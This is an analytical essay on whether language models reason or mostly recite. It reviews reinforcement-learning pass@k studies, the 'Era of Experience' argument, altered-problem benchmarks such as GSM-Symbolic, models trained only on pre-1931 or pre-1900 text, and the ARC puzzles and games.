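The *inductive closure* adds whatever one can infer by generalizing from examples, as Treutlein's model did when it worked out a function from its inputs and outputs. Each generalization allows new deductions, which can lead to further generalizations, and so on.

The deductive closure is less of a limit than it sounds, because in mathematics it includes every theorem that follows from the axioms, even those whose proofs nobody will ever find. The practical limit is how much of the closure a system can reach in a reasonable time, which often depends on having the right concepts. A new definition doesn't make any new theorems provable, but it can make a proof short enough to find. Tsvi's doubts about whether models can come up with concepts therefore apply within the closure as well as beyond it.

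Demski wasn't sure that anything like the models of 2025 could reach this ceiling. They resembled students who had memorized their textbooks without doing any of the exercises. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in effect makes a model do the exercises.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

The exercises might teach a model to solve new problems, or they might only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving models many tries at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

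pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model, one that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, solves problem A on 2% of tries and problem B on 1%. After the training, it solves A on 40% of tries and never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 try | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Trained model, 1 try | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Base model, 256 tries | 99.4% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained model, 256 tries | almost 100% | 0% | 50% |

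The trained model scores 13 times higher than the base model with one try, but with 256 tries the base model can be expected to solve almost twice as many problems as the trained one. The training made the model much more reliable on A, but it added no ability and removed one that the base model had.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. They tested models from several sources, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult math problems and tested it on other problems from the same collection.

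| Training steps | Solved with 1 try | Solved with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a hard high school math contest, a base model solved 23 given enough tries. The trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Only one of the trained model's 20 was a task the starting model hadn't solved.

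Lucky guesses are a problem with this method. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

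The paper also examines distillation, in which a smaller model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation increased the number of problems a model could solve, even when models were allowed many tries. So in these experiments imitation gave a model new abilities, while learning from its own attempts mostly didn't. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that imitation was the original source of those abilities.

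Yue and colleagues suggest why language models might differ from AlphaGo Zero in this respect. A language model chooses among a vast number of possible texts, nearly all of them nonsense, and only its pretraining steers it toward sensible ones. Texts that stray from familiar patterns usually fail, so reinforcement learning discourages them. The human knowledge that makes learning possible at first may later keep the model from exploring.

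### How abilities can go missing in the average

Nguyen describes an early opposing result, *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could increase the range of problems a model solved if training continued for long enough, at least on reasoning tasks unlike those the model already did well. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tried to reconcile this finding with the results of Yue and colleagues.

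In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on either the easier or the harder part of a set of math problems, then gave it 128 tries at each problem in a different, olympiad-level set. Training on the hard problems raised its score slightly, from 68.8% to 69.9%, and training on the easy ones lowered it to 66.4%. When they trained on the hard problems for four times as long, the overall score fell because the model was forgetting how to do easy problems, but it kept getting better at problems the base model had never solved. Forgetting matters less on unfamiliar tasks, where a model starts with little to forget, which could explain why ProRL found gains.

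In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a network to recognize handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were rare, then switched to reinforcement learning. The range of images it could classify correctly shrank, which didn't happen to a network that began reinforcement learning from random weights. The difference resembles the one between language models and AlphaGo Zero, though a digit classifier is much simpler than either.

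Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 is almost bound to fall under the usual kind of training. Developers often give a model eight tries per problem. If one succeeds, the best estimate of the model's chance of success per try is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, within about one part in 700 trillion of 1. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise the score, but it can lower scores on other problems by narrowing the range of approaches the model tries.

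Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed on all 256 tries. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them but stopped being able to solve a larger number of others, so the total it could solve fell. They then trained only on problems where all eight tries had failed. In the common version of this training, the model learns nothing from such problems, but here the software made every failed attempt less likely, which pushed the model toward other approaches. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

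A refined version of their method also preserved old abilities, but the gains were uneven. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, only three more problems out of 30. On two other hard problem sets, the share was about the same as the base model's.

Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If it succeeds on one try in a thousand, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. Some "new" abilities may therefore be old ones that the first test missed. But a model that assigns even a tiny probability to every possible text would eventually produce any proof. Pass@k can show that a model could find a solution within k tries, but which problems count as impossible depends on k.

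It is also a poor measure of how useful a model is. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer gets far more from a model that is right 40% of the time than from one that is right 2% of the time.

### When reliability becomes a new ability

Making a model more reliable may also give it new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier" to long solutions, which fail if any step fails. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 tries, so even with 256 tries it has less than a 0.4% chance of success. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will solve the long problem 61% of the time on a single try.

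The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that were practically out of reach before. Reinforcement learning could in this way bring a model closer to the deductive closure of what it knows. Reinforcement learning wouldn't help with a problem that needs an idea the model never comes up with, because a step with a 0% chance of success stays at 0% however reliable the other steps become.

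Studies of what changes inside a model mostly favor the view that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities. Nguyen and colleagues predicted the outputs of models trained this way quite accurately by treating the training as a small, linear change to the base model. The same approximation failed badly for models trained on written solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

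Methods that stop old abilities from disappearing don't necessarily add new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes one such method and says that expanding what a model can do takes something more, such as search, tools or a carefully ordered series of problems.

All of this evidence about pass@k comes from models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, including those behind that year's mathematical proofs. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the success of reinforcement learning can depend on the quality of the base model. A poor base model sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, and the reward then reinforces that reasoning. Results from small models may therefore understate how effective reinforcement learning is in large ones.

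The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can add some abilities, at least when developers aim it at problems the model can't yet solve, but as usually done, it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues were right about the average, but a model whose average falls may still have learned something new.

### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, agree with the skeptics that human data limits current systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the remedy is to rely much more on experience. They say that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't take it past people in important fields. They add that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs aren't in the existing data, and that developers have used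 up, or will soon use up, most of the data sources that could improve a strong model.

They illustrate this with history. A system that learned to reason from people's thoughts 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world. They say a system that never does this will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge, however well it reasons.

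They think future systems should learn continuously over months or years, instead of having short conversations and carrying nothing over from them. They also want rewards to come from the real results of a system's actions. If an expert only reads and rates an AI's cake recipes, the AI can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realizes, but it could if people baked the cake and said how it tasted. Rewards could also come from exam results, heart rates or the strength of a new material. People would still choose the goals, and their feedback would adjust how the system combines these signals.

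Their main recent example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. In 2024, it became the first program to perform at medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems worked only in simulations with clear rules and a precise reward. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go, but systems like it could not handle open-ended problems. Language models became able to handle a broader range of problems by learning from people, but in the process they lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton hope to combine both abilities, and they think existing technology is a strong enough foundation.

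Silver and Sutton's diagnosis is close to Byrnes's, since both admire systems that learn by trial and error and keep getting better. But they would also count adapting to feedback in the prompt as learning, even if the model's weights don't change, whereas Byrnes thinks this can't replace years of learning. Silver and Sutton also say little about how a system would learn quickly when feedback takes a long time to arrive. A Go program can play millions of games in a few days, but a drug trial can take years, and they expect such delays to slow AI's progress.

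### What learning from experience has produced

By late 2026, the leading models still combined human data with experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released that September, credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). The model had already helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, which shows how much the combination can do but not how far experience alone could go.

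Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that will pursue his approach. *Era of Experience* (2026), an essay about his plans, puts the company's first funding round at around a billion dollars, reportedly a record for a European startup. The funding shows that investors expect a lot from the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea works. Before he left, Silver said that DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to discover a new reinforcement learning algorithm that did better than the ones people had designed. If machines can improve the learning procedure itself, that weakens one of the skeptics' main doubts, although DeepMind's system still learned from a great deal of simulated practice.

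### Whether the skills transfer

A skeptic can accept that reinforcement learning adds new skills but object that they are narrow. On this view, a model reasons well about new problems in fields where it has practiced, but elsewhere it falls back on the weaker ability it got from pretraining. Practice would then be another way for a weak reasoner to pass an exam, like the worked answers in Tsvi's argument. Others reply that a model also learns general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking its work, which should help with almost anything.

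There is good evidence of transfer between similar tasks. When Yue and colleagues trained a model on one set of math problems, its score on a different set, with one try per problem, rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. But some of that gain may have little to do with mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when grading was less strict about where the final answer appeared, so part of what models learn in early training is how to present their answers.

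Scores in very different fields are a harder test. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, on many benchmarks, including these:

| Subject and benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what software does without its source code (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Scientific tasks at a command line (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
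| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| Health questions for professionals (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The largest gains were mostly in work that a computer can check. We'd expect this if skills from reinforcement learning stayed fairly close to the tasks a model practiced. If the training had greatly improved the model's general reasoning, scores in medicine and biology would probably have risen more.

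The comparison is only suggestive. A point on one benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on another, and some questions in medicine depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The pattern also has exceptions, such as DeepSWE, a programming benchmark on which the score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. OpenAI says it gave the model targeted training for professional work, but its announcement doesn't separate the effects of that training from those of better pretraining.

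One result in the same announcement suggests the opposite. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. A model that had learned only narrow skills shouldn't be able to do this, unless the games were more like its training than they appeared.

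## Tests on altered problems and withheld knowledge

Developers don't publish most of their training data, so researchers can't easily check whether a test resembles something a model was trained on. Instead, they can change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, or train a model without some piece of knowledge and see how well it performs.

Changing the problem takes much less work. In an old riddle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides him. If the question says the boat holds all three, the answer is a single trip. A model that still describes the usual seven crossings has recognized the riddle without thinking about the question.

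### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks that language models did well, including addition. In base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten, 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over, so you write 4, carry 1 and get 84. The method is the same, so a model that has learned how carrying works should be able to do both.

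These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, when it reasoned step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98% | 39% |
| Working out what a program does (counting list positions from 0, then from 1) | 74% | 25% |
| Logic (premises that fit common sense, then premises that violate it) | 99% | 83% |
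| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (normal setup, then knights and bishops swapped) | 88% | 54% |
| Writing code to draw an object (upright, then upside down) | 86% | 51% |

Wu and colleagues also checked that the models had understood each change. GPT-4 could always identify the starting positions of the knights and bishops in the altered chess game, but it judged the openings barely better than chance.

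Familiarity explains GPT-4's scores on sums in different bases better than difficulty does. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11, and GPT-4 did better in base 16 (74%) than in base 11 (57%). Some altered tasks may be harder, since sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But sums in base 8 have more digits still, and GPT-4 got 60% of those right.

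GPT-4 still did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and models that were good at the usual version of a task also tended to be good at the altered one, so the results don't show that GPT-4 was only reciting. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, which is close to the "mostly crystallized" hypothesis. They expected that people would also do worse on the altered tasks if rushed, but could do them given enough time.

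GPT-4's score in base 9 also rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. This could mean that it had the ability all along and needed a reminder, or that the examples taught it the method.

### Grade-school math with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school math problems from 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made longer versions with extra conditions. Other versions added a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

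Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including these five:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 46% | 40% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92% | 88% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

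They concluded that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. That seems too strong for GPT-4o, which did as well with new names and numbers as with the old ones, and for o1-preview, which handled the extra conditions.

The irrelevant details are better evidence, because every model did much worse when problems included them. Still, some of these questions might mislead a careful reader. One gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins, mentions that the buyers will give a few of each to charity, and asks how much more the loaves cost. Both o1 models wrongly left the donated items out of the calculation. But people normally mention things because they matter, and school problems rarely contain a number you don't need, so the mistake may come from a reasonable guess about what the question meant.

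### How much of the drop was real

Changing the names and numbers produced small drops in many models' scores, but Desi Ivanova and two colleagues argued in 2025 that many of these drops were not statistically significant. With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 87 right could have scored 84 or 90 on another set of equal difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this treats each answer as a weighted coin flip, whereas someone who understood a problem would get every version of it right. That would be true of an ideal reasoner, but people sometimes make arithmetic mistakes on problems they understand.

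Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. Only eight showed a significant change in performance, and five of those showed none under any of four other prompt formats. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder.

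Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the point about arithmetic and checked the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's calculations. It got 98.9% of them right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the actual drop was 8 points. So arithmetic slips probably explain some of the drop for that model, but not most of it.

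A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 problems are too few to detect a small one. Długosz and colleagues also didn't retest OpenAI's models or the problems with irrelevant details, so their criticism doesn't apply to the strongest result. It does undermine the general claim that language models can't reason, which was based partly on drops that many of the models may not have had.

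### Contamination

The original problems had been online for years, so models may have trained on some of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested this as one reason 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical set of new versions. Wigbels and colleagues found a similar gap between public and unpublished quiz questions. But all 25 models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be a little easier than the new versions, nearly every model would have done better on them even without having trained on them.

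Altering a problem prevents a model from succeeding by recalling a memorized answer, but the model may have practiced the same kind of alteration. A computer can generate any number of base-9 sums with correct answers, and the GSM-Symbolic templates are public. Altered problems therefore become less informative with age. A failure in 2023 showed that GPT-4's skill was narrower than it looked, but if a 2026 model adds perfectly in base 9, it may understand number bases or may have practiced on a million such sums.

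But practice on altered problems doesn't always carry over. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It got slightly better at those and worse at problems with two extra conditions.

### Easy questions for the models of 2026

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice text questions, some of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to state on its website that this average beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim.

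*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tests models on questions that most people find easy. The researchers wrote new questions so that no model could have trained on them. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for AI than easy questions in general.

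The exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter standard, a model earned credit for a family only if it answered all four questions correctly on each of four tries, which required 16 correct answers. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

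If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families rather than being random slips on easy questions. Even in those families they usually get some answers right, since the five best models could solve every family when they needed only one success in four tries.

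Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the exam's 544 questions, so many mistakes would involve them anyway, but not this many. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a different test of visual intuition, traced 53% of failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest came from wrong guesses about things the picture didn't show directly.

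Failing to see which mug is steaming doesn't show that a model reasons badly. Giving models more time to reason also helped much less on visual questions than on text, which is consistent with a problem in perception. So the visual results support the claim that models are jagged, but they are much weaker evidence about fluid intelligence than GPT-4's mistakes were in 2023. The text questions are more relevant. Some require a model to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, or to follow an instruction that goes against its usual way of answering, and models sometimes failed these.

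### Taking the knowledge out

Tsvi's test of removing angular momentum from the training text would rule out copying but be hard to carry out. Angular momentum measures how much an object is rotating. It stays the same unless something twists the object, which is why a figure skater spins faster after pulling in her arms.

Deleting every passage that uses the term would be fairly easy, but the idea also appears, often under other names, in explanations of gyroscopes, planetary orbits and the behavior of electrons. Leaving those explanations in could give the model the answer, and removing them all would remove the evidence it would need to work out the idea. The test would also require training a large model from scratch, which is very expensive.

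A simpler method is to train a model only on text written before an idea existed, so nobody has to decide which passages depend on it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915.

### A language model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe the largest model of this type that they knew of in April 2026. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the 1931 cutoff because American copyright had expired on everything published before then.

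They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Comparing the two separates the effect of the old text from that of the model's size. Talkie did about as well as the twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Some of talkie's remaining gap may come from transcription errors rather than missing ideas. Software has to turn photographs of old pages into text, and it makes many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human-typed versions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

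Keeping later facts out of old text is also hard. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could name New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. More accurate modern transcription software doesn't solve the problem, because it sometimes inserts modern facts.

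None of that would help a model write a computer program, but it would be a serious problem for Hassabis's test, which a single footnote about curved space could invalidate. The chat version of talkie has a further problem because Levine and colleagues trained it with two recent Claude models, one that judged its answers and one that conversed with it.

### Learning Python from examples

Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so Levine and colleagues tested whether models like talkie could learn Python, a programming language, from a prompt. They trained pairs of models of increasing size, one on old text and the other on modern text. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 tries at each problem in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. A problem counted as solved if any try worked.

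The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Neither group did well. The chart of the results goes up only to 25%, a low score with so many tries. Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

In the best example, the prompt contains a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model has to write the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

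That may be right, since Talkie could have known from old books that shifting back undoes a shift forward, and recognized that the plus sign was the part to change. But the prompt supplied the rest of the program. In Chollet's terms, the experience given to the model already contained nearly all of the solution, so little difficulty was left. Even a model that merely copied the function with small random changes might make the right change within 100 tries.

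A model trained on old text needs some examples of Python in the prompt, because nobody could guess the language's rules without seeing any. A correct program is stronger evidence of skill the further it goes beyond those examples. If the model wrote a ten-line program whose steps appeared nowhere in the prompt, luck and copying would be poor explanations. Levine and colleagues don't claim that talkie has done anything like this, and they say the ability has a long way to go before it is notable.

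### Why a small model's failure says little

Talkie is tiny by current standards. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For talkie, that is 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²² operations. By the same estimate, the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, used about 1,800 times as much.

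On math problems with two extra conditions, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 5% and the 27-billion-parameter one scored 63%. If researchers had tested only the small model, they might have concluded that models trained this way can't handle problems of that length. The BabyLM organizers found that in-context learning, which the Python test depends on, appears only after a model has trained on a lot of text.

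A larger talkie might not succeed either. Its modern twin, a model of the same size trained on the web, also failed most of the Python problems, so much of talkie's failure is due to its size. The gap between the twins comes from missing knowledge. If it narrowed as the models grew, that would be evidence that large models can make up for missing knowledge by reasoning. If both models kept improving but the gap stayed as wide, the skeptics would have a good argument.

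Levine and colleagues planned a successor at the level of GPT-3 for the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That much text is still less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 trained on. Unless researchers find a way to learn more from the same text, no model trained only on old writing will be comparable to the leading models of 2026, which are the ones people disagree about.

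### Teaching a model from 1900 new physics

Michael Hla built smaller models to test whether they could arrive at modern physics. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens written before 1900. Another model, described in Hla's *GPT-1905*, is the same size and was trained on about 40 billion tokens up to 1905, just before Einstein published special relativity.

Hla gave GPT-1900 extra training rather than simply asking it for new theories. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the training for one version, which began with physics texts and physics conversations, followed by reinforcement learning on experimental results that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. If light is a wave, a bright enough light of any color should do this, but dim blue light can do it where bright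 red light can't. The model had to work out why its physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on the physics test.

This is more impressive if the model came up with the explanations itself than if its training led it to them, and the training could have done so in several ways. Someone who knew the later physics chose the contradictions, so the model never had to identify which odd results mattered. Physicists at the time had to pick them out from many others that turned out to be mistakes.

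The reward is a bigger problem. If the grader favored answers that sounded like modern physics, training would push the model toward such answers whether or not it could work out the reasons for them. The model would be like a child playing hot and cold, who finds a hidden object by following calls of "warmer" and "colder" without working out where it is. The model's documentation doesn't describe how answers were graded, so we can't tell how much of the 0.58 comes from this.

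Hla also chose this version because it scored highest on the physics test of all the versions in its training run. Scores go up and down during training, partly by luck, so the highest one is probably a little higher than the model's ability justifies.

A cleaner test would give the model some experimental results from the period and reward it for predicting others that it hadn't been given. Its score would then depend on what the experiments found, as Silver and Sutton recommend, so it could get full marks with a theory that nobody had thought of. The model would still need to be much larger. GPT-1900's first stage of training used about a fiftieth of the computation that talkie's did.

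### Whether a model could make Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that a larger language model would fail Hassabis's test too. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction goes from a rule, such as "rain makes the street wet", to its consequences, such as a wet street when it rains. Induction goes from many wet streets on rainy days to the rule. Abduction goes from a surprising observation, such as a street that is wet on only one side, to an explanation, perhaps that someone has been washing a car.

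Zahavy thinks AI is good at induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but that neither would have led to general relativity. There was too little data for induction. Newton's theory of gravity predicted nearly everything correctly, and the one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Deduction wouldn't have worked either, because it needs premises, and the ones that lead to general relativity were missing.

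Einstein arrived at the central idea of general relativity by imagining a man falling from a roof, who wouldn't feel his own weight. He concluded that someone in a small closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Zahavy argues that this idea came from imagined physical experience, which a model trained on text doesn't have. He thinks AI will need simulated worlds where it can try things out.

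Zahavy concedes that AI might be able to do much of the rest of the work. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, and might notice that Newton's physics conflicted with the theory of electromagnetism. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistake, and lost two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find that kind of mistake. He limits his proposal for simulated worlds to the physical sciences, so it doesn't imply that AI can't have new ideas in mathematics.

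The paper reports no experiment, and its main argument is incomplete. Einstein used physical imagination, but that doesn't show it was the only way to reach his theory of gravity. Most people who understand the falling man thought experiment learned it from a written description, so words can convey at least some of what Zahavy thinks they can't. The point about errors is also weaker for a language model than for a system that predicts orbits. Physicists had written about their dissatisfaction with Newton's account of gravity, and the training text would include those writings even though the measurements gave no cause for concern.

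Zahavy also accepts that Chollet's ARC puzzles require abduction, because they give too few examples for ordinary induction. He denies only that they test the physical kind of abduction that Einstein used. So if models do well on those puzzles, Zahavy would have to narrow his claim that models lack a mechanism for abduction to a claim about physical intuition.

Hassabis's choice of date may make his test easier than he intended. Einstein had the thought about falling in 1907 and published the principle soon afterward, mostly in German, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read about the jump that Zahavy considers the hard part. A 1906 cutoff would require the model to make that jump itself.

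Failing either version would be only weak evidence against fluid intelligence, because almost nobody could pass. Suppose we start out 20% confident that a model has strong fluid intelligence, and that general relativity would be found by 5% of strong reasoners, a generous estimate, and by one in 10,000 weak ones. If the model succeeded, our confidence should rise to about 99%. If it failed, our confidence should fall only to about 19%. A large model's failure on Byrnes's test, which requires learning linear algebra from a textbook, would be stronger evidence, because ordinary students can do this.

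## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and games

Researchers can choose problems that knowledge does little to solve, instead of taking knowledge away from a model. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose and published them in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. One hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles contain no words and rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another.

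### The first two versions

Every puzzle in the original set, ARC-AGI-1, has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winning program solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became much larger over the next four years but still did badly.

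That changed in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet cofounded with Mike Knoop, treats the two models' results as the first sign of "non-zero fluid intelligence" in a leading AI system. The paper adds that models without this kind of reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules or steps in each puzzle, which takes people about 300 seconds to solve. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%, which *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* counts as above the human baseline. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows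 past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player has to find the relevant information, whereas a grid puzzle gives it all at once. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, cd82, the player has to turn a container of paint and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern in the corner of the screen. The screen changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

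Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

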